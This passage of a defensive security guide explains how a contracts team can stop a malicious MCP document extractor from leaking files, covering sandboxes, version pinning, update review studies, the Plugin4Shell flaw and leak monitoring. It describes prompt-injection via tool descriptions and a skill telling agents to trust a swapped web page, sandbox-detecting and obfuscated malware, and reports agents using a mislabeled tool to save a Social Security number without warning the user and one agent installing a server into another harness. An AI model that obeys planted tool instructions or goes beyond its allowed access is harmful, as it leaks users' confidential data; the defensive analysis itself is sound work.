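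Few clients seem ready to do this. The maintainers reported in March 2026 that no MCP client showed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. Codex does use one of the other hints, by always asking for approval before it calls an MCP tool marked as destructive. But an extractor that uploads a copy of a lease doesn't destroy anything, so its publisher could honestly set that hint to false.

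Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open at the time, including one on trust and sensitivity that GitHub and OpenAI wrote together. The maintainers suggest asking whether each proposal is a hint or a contract. If an annotation is useful only when it is true, they want something else to enforce it, such as the software that runs the tool.

### What agent products restrict by default

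Several coding agents come with network restrictions, but a restriction on the agent's commands may not apply to its MCP servers. The table compares four set-ups.

| Product | Default | Processes covered | Local MCP servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Sandbox off | Shell commands and the programs they start | Outside, with the user's full access |
| Codex on the user's machine | Network off | Commands the agent runs | Not described as covered |
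| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Firewall on, with a list of allowed addresses | Processes the agent starts through its command-line tool | Outside |
| GitHub Copilot CLI's local sandbox | Public preview | Shell commands, built-in searches and local servers | Inside |

The entry for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, follows Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026. For Codex, OpenAI's *Sandbox* page says the sandbox covers commands the agent starts, and its *Model Context Protocol* page describes a local MCP server as a separate process. Neither page says the sandbox covers those servers, so a team should assume they run outside it until a test shows otherwise. The firewall details for Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant for programmers, come from GitHub, and the local sandbox details come from *GitHub Copilot Sandboxing*, a page on a personal website.

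Even with Claude Code's sandbox turned on, version 2.4 could therefore still upload every contract, because the extractor runs as an MCP server, outside the sandbox. If the same code were a script in a skill, the agent would run it as a shell command inside the sandbox. By default, the upload would then need someone's approval in an interactive session, and the prompt would show the unfamiliar address, which the prompt to extract a lease does not.

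By default, commands run in Claude Code's sandbox can read most of the computer, including files that store passwords and other credentials. The sandbox blocks access only to credentials that someone has listed.

Claude Code also runs commands without its sandbox by default if a component the sandbox requires isn't installed, and on native Windows there is no sandbox at all. Administrators can change a setting so that Claude Code refuses to start instead.

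A team can restrict Claude Code's MCP servers by wrapping an individual server in Anthropic's sandbox software, which is available separately, or by running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine. The agent usually has to reach its model's provider and perhaps several other services, and an extractor in the same container could contact all of them. A separate sandbox lets the team block all of the extractor's network access without changing the agent's.

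GitHub acknowledges that sophisticated attacks may get past the Copilot firewall. It also offers a separate program, described in its *Agentic Workflow Firewall*, that restricts automated agent workflows to listed domains and logs their traffic. One suggested use is debugging the network behaviour of MCP servers. A team could use the log to see which addresses a server tries to contact before deciding which to allow.

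Some products instead restrict which servers can run. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes lists that companies can enforce in the Copilot app, Copilot CLI and the VS Code editor. A malformed policy blocks servers instead of letting them through. GitHub warns that a server's label is not a security control, because users can rename servers. The lists only control which servers can run, so a permitted extractor could still upload documents.

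Hosted tools can bypass the team's network. According to OpenAI, some MCP servers used by its agent service connect from the customer's environment, while remote ones connect from OpenAI's service. A firewall in the contracts team's office can't block traffic between OpenAI and a hosted extractor, so the team has to control which documents reach the agent and which hosted tools the agent can call.

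Users can also switch protections off. OpenClaw lets them disable both its sandbox and its checks on plugin signatures (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, *Taming OpenClaw*, 2026).

### A small test of sandboxing

*Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026) tested whether off-the-shelf controls work on commercial coding agents. Gore ran 23 tests on Claude Code and Codex, first with every action allowed and then with added controls. These included a sandbox called nono, which wrapped the whole agent and used the operating system to enforce its limits. Programs started inside the sandbox inherit its limits, so the limits should also apply to local MCP servers.

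| Agent | Sandbox tests, no added controls | Sandbox tests, with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 58.3% | 100% |
| Codex | 50.0% | 83.3% |
| Pi, an open-source harness | 66.7% | 100% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of six sandbox tests. If so, Claude Code rose from 3.5 points to 6 and Codex from 3 to 5. Gore reports that the controls caused no undesirable delay.

Getting the address rules to work was harder. On Codex, the sandbox's domain filter and the agent's own network proxy conflicted when both tried to listen on the same machine, and Gore couldn't fix this. On Claude Code, he had to allow Anthropic's addresses and every subdomain of Datadog, a monitoring company, because the agent otherwise lost its connection to the model. Datadog has many other customers, so an extractor sharing that sandbox might be able to send data to someone else's Datadog account.

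Limiting file access matters even when no tool is leaking. Gore asked the agent Pi to install a malicious MCP server as a test. Pi doesn't support installing MCP servers, so it searched the computer, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there. A sandbox that hid other programs' settings would have prevented this.

The results are weak evidence about version 2.4. Gore designed the tests to show whether a control works at all, and the sandbox tests mostly used simple prompts, with a forbidden folder as the target. They didn't measure how well a sandbox contains code that a publisher wrote to escape it. They do show that sandboxing can block forbidden actions without making a coding agent unusable, at least on one researcher's machine.

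### Three ways to run the extractor

If the local OCR is good enough, the offline container is the safest choice. If it isn't, the team can either let the extractor contact one OCR service or use a fully hosted tool.

| | Offline and local | Local, with one approved OCR address | Fully hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks it stops | Direct uploads and theft of other files | Uploads to other addresses and theft of other files | Theft of other files, because the tool's code runs elsewhere |
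| Leaks it can't stop | Instructions in the returned text that make the agent use another tool | The same, plus anything the tool sends to the approved address or the vendor keeps | The same instructions, plus anything the operator keeps or passes on |
| Accuracy | Depends on the local engine, probably worst on faint scans and handwriting | Vendor's engine for difficult pages | Vendor's engine for every page |
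| Maintenance | Container, OCR engine and language data | The same, plus the address rule and vendor contract | Little software, but a contract and terms to review |
| Delay | Processing on the team's machine | About 0.6 seconds to upload a document, plus processing | About 0.8 seconds for the larger encoded file, plus processing |

The table assumes that the sandbox works and that a hosted tool comes without a local connector program.

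Upload time is negligible at 40 scans a day. The main drawback of working offline is that the local engine misreads some pages, so the team should measure the staff time needed to correct them. If two of the 40 scans are too garbled to use and each takes a person 15 minutes to correct, that is half an hour of work a day, or about ten and a half hours a month. The team can compare that time with the price and risk of sending the scans to a vendor. To estimate the number of unusable scans, it can run the local engine on old contracts whose text the team already has.

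The sandbox should have no direct route to the internet, only a connection to a proxy, a program that forwards requests to permitted addresses. Each permitted address needs a narrow rule, and how much a rule allows depends on the product. In Copilot's firewall, an entry for a domain also allows all its subdomains, while an entry for a full web address can limit traffic to one path on one server. In Codex, an entry for an exact name allows only that name.

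The proxy can also let traffic through to the wrong destination. Claude Code's built-in proxy relies on the server name that the program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic by default. Anthropic warns that a program could exploit this to reach a server outside the list, and that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can open ways to send data out. Codex tries to block approved names that lead to private addresses inside the company's network, but OpenAI recommends additional lower-level controls if hostile name servers are a concern.

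The OCR vendor's address also serves its other customers, so a malicious extractor could send the documents to somebody else's account there without breaking the address rule. To prevent this, the team's proxy can add the team's own access key and reject requests that carry another, though it has to decrypt the traffic to do so. In a related Claude Code feature, a command gets a placeholder and the proxy substitutes the real key on approved requests. This protects the key from theft but doesn't stop the command from using a different one.

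### When the OCR vendor needs to see the page

Suppose the team allows the extractor to send pages to its vendor for OCR. As with a hosted tool, the team can't observe whether the vendor deletes each page or keeps it for training. An address rule can't distinguish the two cases, because the requests go to the same address with the same contents either way.

Decrypting the traffic doesn't solve this, because the page is supposed to be in the request, but it lets the team catch excess data. A proxy could reject a whole PDF when the extractor should send one page, or stop the traffic if 800 pages leave on a day when only 80 needed help.

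A better design runs the extractor offline and has it return the numbers of the pages it couldn't read. A small program written by the team then turns those pages into images and sends them to the vendor. The images leave out the file name, embedded metadata and any attachments. Even if the extractor's publisher added upload code, the extractor would have no connection, and the team would control everything in the request.

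The team should also ask whether the vendor sells a version that runs on the customer's own machines. Running that version without network access would avoid the problem. However, the licence may require the program to report usage to the vendor, and the team would then have to restrict that connection.

If neither the local engine nor a self-hosted version works, the team can reduce what the vendor receives by sorting documents, redacting them and splitting the work.

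### Sorting documents before they leave

The team could divide its scans into those it may send to an OCR vendor and those it must process locally or have a person read. The second group would include contracts whose confidentiality terms forbid sharing and documents with medical or identity details.

A program can't sort a scanned document by its text until software has extracted that text. The team can first sort scans by what it already knows, such as the sender and the folder they arrived in. Running text recognition locally, even if the results are poor, may also be enough to find the other company's name or the word "confidential". Anything the program can't classify should stay on the machine.

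The harness should enforce the limits on what a tool receives. For example, it could give the program that contacts the vendor access only to a folder of cleared scans. If the model decided each time whether a lease was sensitive, the team would again be relying on its judgement, which hidden text in a PDF could influence.

If 10 of the 40 daily scans must stay local and the sorting mistakenly sends 5% of those 10 to the vendor, the vendor receives one restricted document every two working days on average, or about ten a month. Keeping every doubtful scan local reduces this number but takes more staff time.

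### Redaction and splitting

Redaction means removing names, account numbers and other identifying details before a page is sent. It works best when a program can find those details reliably, but the team sends pages to the vendor because the local engine can't read them. Redaction software that relies on that engine's output will miss names on those faint pages.

Even good redaction software can miss names, and one missed name can be enough to identify a tenant. If the software finds each name 95% of the time, independently, it has only a 36% chance of finding every name in a lease with 20 names. At 99%, the chance rises to 82%.

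On standard forms, the team can cover fixed areas such as the letterhead and signature block without reading them. A person could redact other pages by hand, but typing out the unreadable lines might be faster. Either way, the team should save the redacted page as a new image with the covered areas erased, because a black box drawn over a PDF can leave the original text underneath, including text added by the scanner's own OCR.

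Splitting sends the vendor only the parts it needs. Suppose all 80 of the day's difficult pages are spread evenly across the 40 daily scans, which hold 800 pages. Sorting keeps a quarter of the scans local, so 60 pages go to the vendor each day. Over 21 working days the vendor receives 1,260 pages, compared with the 84,000 that version 2.4 would upload.

The team could go further and send images of single lines, each with a random reference number, then put the text back together locally. The vendor would see fragments of clauses, but some lines would still contain a name and a price, and the vendor might reconstruct a page from lines that arrived together from one account. Accuracy could also fall, because OCR software often uses surrounding words to resolve unclear letters. Dividing the lines between two vendors would give each less text, but the team would have to check and agree terms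 with both.

### What only the contract can control

For the pages it still sends to the tool, the team depends on the terms it checked before installation. If those terms require notice before any change to them, the team has time to stop sending pages.

The team should also ask for evidence, such as an independent audit of the vendor's deletion process. An audit examines only a sample of systems over a limited period, but it provides some information about the vendor's servers that a sandbox can't.

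If the team finds out that the vendor has broken its promises, it may be able to claim compensation. Compensation doesn't help with contracts that forbid any disclosure to third parties. Those contracts have to stay on machines the team controls, even if someone has to type out the pages by hand.

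## Approving updates to a tool already in use

The contracts team examined version 2.3 of the extractor, but the harness stored the approval under the tool's name, `extract_text`. Version 2.4 has the same name, description and inputs, so the stored permission covers it too. If a lawyer once marked the tool as always allowed, the new code runs without an approval prompt.

Kan and colleagues tested seven agent harnesses and found that permissions could persist after the code behind a tool had changed, a problem they call the tool update gap. They argue that an approval should apply only to the exact code someone examined, so that any change cancels it.

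### How an update reaches a running agent

A harness usually starts a local tool by running a saved command. If that command doesn't name a version, an update can arrive like this:

1. The publisher uploads version 2.4 to a package registry on Saturday.
2. On Monday a lawyer opens the agent. The harness runs the saved command, which downloads the newest release.
3. The harness asks the extractor's server for its list of tools and gets the same name, description and inputs as on Friday.
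4. The harness finds the stored permission for `extract_text` and applies it.
5. The first lease of the day goes through the new code.

A colleague who left the agent open over the weekend will keep running version 2.3 until the extractor restarts, so two people in the same office can be using different code on the same day.

Red Hat (2026) warns that reinstalling a plugin with no pinned version installs whatever is on the publisher's default branch at that moment. Claude Code and Codex update installed plugins in the background by default, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026).

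### The tool update gap study

Kan and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the releases of one tool but not the harness, the model, the user's request or any other tool. They tested Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose. The user's request was to clean up a Markdown document (plain text with simple formatting marks) and return the whole text. The harmful version of the cleaning tool also had one of three goals:

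- read a separate file of credentials and send it to an outside receiver
- place an order through an online service
- overwrite a research note with specified text

The credentials were fake, the researchers ran the receiving services themselves, and all the traffic stayed on one computer.

The experiment included tools that were harmful when first submitted and harmless tools that became harmful through an update. The harmful behaviour came either from the tool's code or from instructions in its description for the model to make an extra call.

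The researchers also added a review before a tool's first use, in which a language model read the tool's code through a component of Cisco's scanner. None of the seven harnesses includes this review by default. In this experiment, the review covered only the first version submitted, so it did not check updates.

Each combination covered 2,100 planned tasks, 100 for each harness and goal.

| | Harm in the tool's code | Harm in instructions to the model |
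|---|---|---|
| Present at first submission | Review stopped every round; no harmful goal reached | Review stopped 95 of 105 rounds; harmful goal reached in 2.9% of tasks |
| Added in an update | Harmful goal reached in 100.0% of tasks; normal task completed in 99.6% | Harmful goal reached in 20.2% of tasks; normal task completed in 96.4% |

The 100.0% is slightly too high, because the detailed results show two failures in the 2,100 tasks, which makes 99.9%.

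The instruction-based updates depended on the model making the extra call. The same model made that call in 297 of 300 tasks in the Claude Code harness and never in OpenCode. The 20.2% figure understates the harm because it counts an overwritten note only if the new text matched the attacker's. Counting every overwritten note would raise it to about 29.5%.

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for the code-based updates, 97.6% for harmful goals and 95.9% for normal tasks. The paper doesn't explain the calculation, but the figures match an average over 42 test conditions. Of these, 21 come from the main experiment, and the other 21 repeat the credential theft in each harness with three other model settings. The theft succeeded about 95.2% of the time with those settings. The 95.9% figure also fits a stricter measure of completion, which requires the right tool, inputs and number of calls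 as well as the right text.

A success rate near 100% is unsurprising for code, which runs whenever the model calls the tool. In a further test with a tool for spreadsheet data, most failures happened because the model passed badly formed input and the tool stopped before doing its job or any harm. The more useful result for the contracts team, shown in the table's code column, is that the review stopped the harmful code every time it was in the first version submitted, but the same code ran almost every time it arrived as an update.

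The study doesn't estimate how often real updates are harmful. The researchers wrote the tools themselves and assumed the user had already accepted the bad release.

### Comparing the old and new files

Kan and colleagues then tested three checks that a team could apply to each update. The simplest check measures how much the tool's file has changed. It compares the old and new files using TLSH, a fingerprint that changes only a little when a file changes a little. The check accepts an update only if the distance *d* between the two fingerprints is below a threshold *t*.

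They tried this on the three harmful updates and 40 legitimate ones, of which 20 were small edits and 20 added features.

| Threshold *t* | Harmful updates blocked | Legitimate updates blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 3 of 3 | 22 of 40 |
| 233 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 40 |

No distance threshold could have blocked all the harmful updates and passed all the legitimate ones. The 20 feature updates had distances from 173 to 221, so any threshold that accepted one of them would also have accepted the updates that stole credentials (156) and placed an order (145).

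The original file was only 808 bytes long, so a few added lines changed much of it. The same lines would change a much smaller share of a larger file. When the researchers added harmful code to files from two real MCP projects, the distances were 9 and 3. A genuine maintenance update to the first project had a distance of 22, compared with 9 for the harmful one.

### Reading the code of each update

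The researchers next applied their code review to every update as well as the first version. The review rejected 98.3% of the harmful updates with readable code and passed all 100 legitimate updates with readable code.

After the tools were processed with PyArmor, which makes Python code unreadable but still able to run, the review rejected only 6.7% of the harmful updates, and the attacks succeeded in 85.0% of all tasks. The review also rejected seven of 100 legitimate updates processed the same way and reached no verdict on two more.

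Two other scanners seem to have responded only to whether the code was readable. SkillFortify rejected every readable update, harmful or legitimate, and accepted every protected one. NVIDIA's SkillSpector did the opposite. A team that tested SkillSpector only on protected malware would see a perfect detection rate, even though SkillSpector also rejected all 20 legitimate updates protected in the same way.

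A reviewer also has to read the whole package. The researchers' review rejected 14 of 15 readable harmful submissions when it had the full source, but accepted all 15 when it had only the first 2,000 characters, because the harmful code came later in the file.

For the extractor, the team can refuse any release in which the publisher's own code is no longer readable. It can't apply this rule to the whole package, because OCR engines often include compiled libraries, which are hard to read in any version. For those, the team has to rely on checking which files changed and testing the new release.

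### Running each update in isolation

The third check runs the updated tool in a sandbox and raises an alert if it does something outside its declared function. It is adapted from SkillDetonate, the automated trial system for skills. The check raised an alert in all 30 runs of the harmful updates and none of the 30 runs of the harmless versions. Obscuring the code didn't help the attacker, because the check observes what the tool does.

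A sandbox test can only observe behaviour that happens during the test. One harmful update acted only on certain inputs, and the test missed it when the test documents didn't include those inputs. Another could detect the sandbox, and it did nothing in any test run but did harm in every ordinary run. The code review rejected the readable form of this update but accepted the protected form, which therefore passed both checks.

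Isolated runs are also slower. In a separate test with long documents, runs averaged 112.8 seconds, versus 18.0 seconds for an earlier set of code reviews. Model fees were about 0.7 cents per run and 0.5 cents per review.

Testing a new release is easy for the contracts team, which could run 20 varied documents through it in about 38 minutes. It is harder for a marketplace, because one run for each of the 177,000 tools in the count that Kan and colleagues cite would take a single machine about 231 days, and every new release would need another run.

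### A procedure for the extractor

No single check is reliable, so the team should hold the approved version in place and use several checks before replacing it.

1. **Pin the approved version by its hash.** A cryptographic hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character gives a different value. The record should cover the package, every library it loads and any OCR language data. The Docker command shown earlier identifies the extractor as `pdf-extractor:2.3`, a label that someone could later attach to a different image. The team should use the image's hash instead and turn off automatic updates.
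2. **Read the changes.** Download the new release without installing it on any working machine, then compare it with the approved one. The reviewer should look for new outside addresses, new libraries, code that runs during installation, wider file access and code that has become unreadable. Version 2.4 adds networking code to a program that previously had none.
3. **Test it again.** Run the old and new releases on the same marked documents, on the isolated machine used for the original trial. Version 2.3 made no connections there, so a connection from version 2.4 stands out immediately.
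4. **Approve the new hash.** A named person records what changed, why the team needs it and which hash they approved. If the release needs a new permission, such as network access, that is a separate decision.
5. **Keep a way back.** Store the old image and its libraries on the team's own machines, because a publisher can delete a release from a registry, as the developer of postmark-mcp did.

Before each start, a small script should calculate the hash of what is about to run and stop the launch if the hash differs from the approved value. The team needs this script even if its harness already supports pinning.

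Pinning also keeps a bad release in place. If the team approves version 2.4 by mistake, the pinned copy keeps working even after the publisher withdraws it. The same happened in the skills.sh campaign. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that people who had installed the skills still had to remove them by hand after the directory took them down. Someone on the team therefore has to follow both new releases and warnings about the pinned versions.

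### Security fixes that arrive late

Delaying an update also delays any fixes it contains. If a team stayed on version 2.3, an attacker who knew of a flaw in that version could exploit it by sending the team a specially made PDF.

Amazon's response to a flaw in its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, shows the advantage of automatic updates. The security company Wiz found that a malicious code project could make the assistant write files outside its permitted folder. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that the fix reached most customers automatically. Customers who had blocked automatic updates had to install it themselves.

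Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) describes a flaw that could let a malicious remote MCP server run code on a developer's Windows computer. OpenCode's developer, Anomaly, fixed it on 28 September without a security advisory. Pillar Security, which had found the flaw, published its report on 19 October. A team that waited for a warning before updating would have stayed exposed for those three weeks without knowing.

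The procedure also takes staff time. If a tool has one release a month and each takes two hours to check, that is 24 hours a year. Ten such tools would take 240 hours, or six working weeks.

Some teams wait a fixed time before accepting any release, so that others find the bad ones first. This works best against hijacked packages, which registries often remove within hours, and less reliably against changes that are harder to notice. Koi exposed the malicious release of postmark-mcp eight days after it appeared, so a team that waited seven days would have installed it the day before. Waiting does not help if nobody else notices the upload in version 2.4.

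The contracts team could sort releases by urgency. If a release repairs a flaw in how the extractor reads PDFs, the team would check its changes and run a short trial the same day. Other releases could wait a week and then go through the full procedure. Because some fixes arrive without an announcement, someone should at least skim the changes in every release when it appears.

The offline sandbox reduces the harm from both mistakes. It blocks the upload in version 2.4, and it stops a malicious PDF that takes over an unrepaired version 2.3 from sending other contracts out directly.

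### Plugin4Shell

Pinning protects the team only if the software checks that the installed code matches the pin. In September 2026, AIR, a security company that sells products for checking agent plugins, disclosed that four widely used coding agents did not make this check. It named the flaw Plugin4Shell.

Marketplaces pin a plugin to a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one snapshot of its code. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents requested the pinned snapshot but never verified that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version. Once the marketplace moved the pin to a newer snapshot, background updates could install the substitute code for existing users.

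In *Plugin4Shell*, Constantin (2026) describes the repair as one line of code that compares what was installed with the pin and stops if they differ. Anthropic added a fix in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. When AIR published its findings, Microsoft had no fix for GitHub Copilot, and Google had decided to retire Gemini CLI instead of repairing it.

GitHub said its platform already blocks the misleading names that the attack on Copilot depends on. AIR's researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere, as IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports. If both are right, a team that uses Copilot could block this route by using only plugins hosted on GitHub, but other bad updates could still get through.

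The fixes also don't stop harmful tool updates. Kan and colleagues ran versions of Claude Code and Codex later than the repaired ones, and both still executed the harmful updates. The repaired software can check that it received the version someone selected, but not whether anyone reviewed it.

*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) recommends turning off automatic updates wherever this verification is incomplete. The contracts team's own script would be a separate check, provided it calculates the hash from the files on disk. A script that only reads the version number the harness reports would have accepted the wrong code too.

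### Content that changes outside the package

A hash covers only the files used to calculate it. In June 2026 AIR demonstrated this with a skill called `brand-landingpage`, advertised as a way to build a web page with Google's design tool Stitch.

*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) found no malicious code in the public copy of the skill. The skill told the agent to consult the Stitch documentation at a given address, treat that page as authoritative, install whatever was missing and avoid bothering the user with the details. These instructions are reasonable for new software, but the address belonged to AIR.

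The link initially led to the real documentation. AIR replaced the page after many people had installed the skill, according to *Fake-Skill umgeht Scanner*, a German article on the demonstration. The skill itself stayed the same, so its hash would still have matched. The scanners AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, had examined the package and passed it.

AIR's replacement page collected only users' email addresses. The company says it reached about 26,000 agents (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*), but nobody has independently confirmed that figure. Hoppe did find the public record showing that a popular GitHub collection had accepted the skill, which was still available there in late September.

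The contracts team should therefore search each release for anything it fetches while running, such as instructions, scripts, models or language data. It can save a copy of what the tool needs, include that copy in the hash and block the original address. The offline extractor already works this way. A skill that must read a live web page can't be fully pinned, so the team would need to limit what the agent can install or send after reading the page.

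### Signatures and provenance records

Some publishers sign their releases, which lets users check that a package came from the holder of a particular key. A provenance record identifies the source code and build system that produced the package. Kan and colleagues recommend both for catching substituted packages, but point out that neither shows what the code does.

The table shows what each check would find after the team had approved version 2.3.

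| What changes | Hash of the approved package | Signature | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher adds an upload | Doesn't match | Valid | Valid |
| A thief with the publisher's registry password uploads a package built elsewhere | Doesn't match | Missing or wrong, if the signing key is safe | Missing or wrong |
| A library changes | Doesn't match, if the hash covers libraries | Valid for the extractor | Valid for the extractor |
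| A linked web page changes | Matches | Valid | Valid |

The first row describes the contracts team's case. The publisher is entitled to sign version 2.4, so the signature would be genuine, but the update would still leak the contracts. An attacker who broke into the publisher's build system could also get a valid signature and an accurate provenance record for malicious code.

According to Kan and colleagues, the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a widely used Linux compression library, came from a maintainer who spent about two years earning trust before adding a backdoor. A check on who made the release would have passed, because the maintainer was authorised.

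Signatures are still worth checking. They could have exposed the copy of postmark-mcp if Postmark had published a signed package for users to compare it with. If the extractor's releases have always been signed and the next one isn't, the team should ask the publisher why before installing it.

### Hosted tools

The team can't pin a hosted tool, because it never receives the code. Ox Security's figures suggest that many MCP servers run this way.

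The harness can hash the tool's name, description and inputs, then ask for approval again if any of them changes. ETDI, a proposal that Kan and colleagues cite, adds signatures and version numbers to these definitions. Such checks could detect a description rewritten to extract the user's conversation, but not an operator who starts saving every page for training, since the definition would stay the same.

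If a hosted tool comes with a connector program, the team can pin that program and review its updates like any other local code. The team can also ask the operator for written notice before changing how the service stores documents, which companies it passes them to or what it uses them for. Every few months, the team can repeat the trial with marked documents.

If the operator doesn't promise notice of changes, the team won't know when to reconsider its approval. It should schedule its own reviews, perhaps every three months, and check the operator's current terms at each one before sending any more contracts.

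## Detecting a leak and responding to it

A tool can pass every check and still leak. A reviewer may miss well-disguised code, or a lawyer may install the extractor on a laptop that has no sandbox. If version 2.4 then runs with an open network connection, the contracts team has to notice the upload, stop it and find out which contracts leaked.

### Why the agent's transcript shows nothing

The extractor uploads the lease between receiving the file path and returning the text, so the upload doesn't appear in the transcript of messages between the user, the model and the tools. Asking the agent whether it sent the lease anywhere won't help, because the model would answer from the same messages and truthfully reply that it only extracted the text.

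The transcript becomes useful once another record has revealed the leak, because it lists every file the agent gave to the extractor.

### Signals outside the agent

| Signal | What the team has to record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Outside connections by each tool | Which process opened each connection | Copies sent through an address the tool legitimately uses |
| Volume sent against volume processed | Bytes the tool sends, and the sizes of the files it opens | Small or compressed copies |
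| New addresses after an update | The tool's earlier addresses and the date of each release | A tool that leaked from its first version |
| Marked documents that turn up elsewhere | A list of the planted traces, and an inbox that someone watches | Copies that nobody acts on |

The first two signals work only if the team can separate the extractor's traffic from the harness's. The harness sends the model's provider at least 12 MB of extracted text a day (200 documents at 60 kB each), and probably several times that, because it usually resends the whole conversation at each step. If each tool runs in its own container, the team can measure each tool's traffic separately. Otherwise, the operating system has to log which process opened each connection.

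The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends logging tool calls, unusual outbound connections, and each time someone enables an add-on or grants it a permission. An investigator can use the logged dates to check whether a new connection began on the day of an update.

Contact with a new address is strong evidence of a leak if the tool contacts one approved service, but almost no evidence if the tool browses the web. The team should compare server names rather than numeric addresses, because large cloud services often change the numbers.

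### Working out how much traffic to expect

The running example has 200 PDFs a day at 1.5 MB each.

| Extractor | Expected traffic a day | Traffic with the leak | What a monitor would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, but uploads every file | 0 MB | 300 MB | Traffic where there should be none |
| Sends 10% of files to an approved OCR service, but uploads every file | 30 MB | 300 MB | Ten times the expected amount |
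| Sends 10% of files to an approved OCR service, and copies 4 others | 30 MB | 36 MB | An ordinary busy day |
| Hosted, and the operator keeps copies | 400 MB | 400 MB | No change |

In the third row, the 6 MB is hard to detect because the legitimate traffic varies. If each document has an independent 10% chance of needing the OCR service, the number of files sent per day has a standard deviation of about 4.2, or 6.4 MB. Normal daily traffic would range from roughly 17 to 43 MB, and differences in file size would widen that range.

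After 11 working days the excess adds up to 66 MB, about three times the standard deviation over that period (21 MB), but by then 44 contracts have leaked. A new client who sends more scans could cause the same rise.

Matching each upload to a tool call works much better than watching total upload volume. The harness log gives the time and path of each file, and a small program can check whether a PDF already contains its text. Such a PDF doesn't need OCR, so a single 1.5 MB upload to the OCR service during its extraction is enough to raise an alarm. The extractor could avoid this by saving the copy and sending it with the next scanned document, but the team would then see a 3 MB upload for a 1.5 MB file. Deleting the sandbox after every document would also leave the extractor nowhere to save the copy.

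Traffic volume is also a poor measure of how much information has left. The text of all 200 contracts the team handled that day comes to 12 MB, and ordinary compression might reduce it to 4 MB, which is less traffic than four complete PDFs. That 4 MB would probably go unnoticed against a baseline of 30 MB, but it would be an obvious fault in an offline extractor.

### Marked documents in daily use

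A marked document can reveal a leak that leaves no unusual traffic, including one at a hosted service. The team can put fake contracts like those from its trial runs, each containing its own email address, in the real inbox for the agent to process with the rest. The team should keep a list of the fakes so that nobody acts on them.

Mail sent to a trace address in a PDF's page text could result from a leak at either the extractor or the model's provider, because both receive the text. An address in the PDF's embedded metadata normally reaches only the extractor, so mail sent to it probably results from a leak there.

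If the extractor copies 4 files in 200 at random, including one marked document a day gives a 35% chance that at least one is copied within a month of 21 working days. Including five a day raises the chance to 88%. But the team learns of the leak only if someone then uses the address in a copied document. A thief looking for people to defraud might use it, while a vendor that feeds pages into a training set probably never would.

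### AudAgent

Some monitoring tools track the personal data in an agent's messages rather than monitoring its network traffic. *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes a program that checks an agent's handling of personal data against a written privacy policy while the agent works.

1. Four language models read the policy separately. For each type of data, they extract how the company collects it, what it uses it for, who else receives it and how long the company keeps it. AudAgent keeps the entries that at least three models agree on.
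2. While the agent runs, Presidio, a Microsoft program that finds personal data in text, searches its messages for items such as names and email addresses. It runs on the user's own machine.
3. AudAgent labels each item with its source, the tool that receives it, whether the task uses it, and how long it has been in use.
4. It checks each label against the policy. A hierarchy of terms lets it treat an email address as "contact information" if the policy uses the broader phrase.
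5. It displays the flow of data in a browser and marks violations in red. In blocking mode, it stops the action.

Zheng and colleagues give a formula for the benefit of voting in the first step. If *M* models each judge an entry correctly with probability *α*, their errors are independent, and *m* of them accept the entry, the chance that it belongs in the policy is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *α*)/*α*)^(2*m* − *M*)).

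If four models are each right 80% of the time and they split three to one, the majority has a 94% chance of being right. This assumes that the models make mistakes independently, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge is an idealisation. The figure is probably optimistic, because models trained on similar material tend to make the same mistakes.

In the first test of AudAgent, an agent running on Claude searched the web for a fictional man called Bob. The user had added a rule against sending personal email addresses to outside tools, and AudAgent flagged the agent's attempt to put Bob's email address in a search.

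The second test is closer to the PDF case. The researchers gave agents running on four models a US Social Security number and asked them to search for it online and save it to a file. All four refused to use a search tool that was openly described. When the tool was described as one that saved files, the Claude and Gemini agents used it without warning the user. The DeepSeek agent warned the user and asked for confirmation, and only the GPT-4o agent refused. Adding AudAgent, with a rule against collecting or disclosing these numbers, blocked the transfer for all four. Newer models may behave differently, but a model given a false description would still have little information for judging the tool.

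AudAgent relies on Presidio to find personal data, but Presidio often missed it in a test on 100 items from each of two datasets.

| Dataset | Share of flagged items that were correct | Share of personal data found |
|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | 86% | 75% |
| Presidio-research | 64% | 52% |

On the harder set, AudAgent would miss almost half the personal details in a document. But if a lease contained five such details and the misses were independent, it would miss all five only about 3% of the time. It is therefore better at detecting that a document with personal data is being sent somewhere than at listing all the personal data in it. The delay it adds is too short to be an obstacle. The paper's text gives 0.29 to 0.51 seconds per task, while its table of timings implies 0.12 to 0.51, with an average of 0.29.

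AudAgent would probably not catch version 2.4. Zheng and colleagues assume that outside tools are "honest-but-curious", meaning that a tool has access only to the data the agent sends it, so AudAgent monitors traffic between the harness, the model and the tools. That traffic would show only a file path going to the extractor and text coming back.

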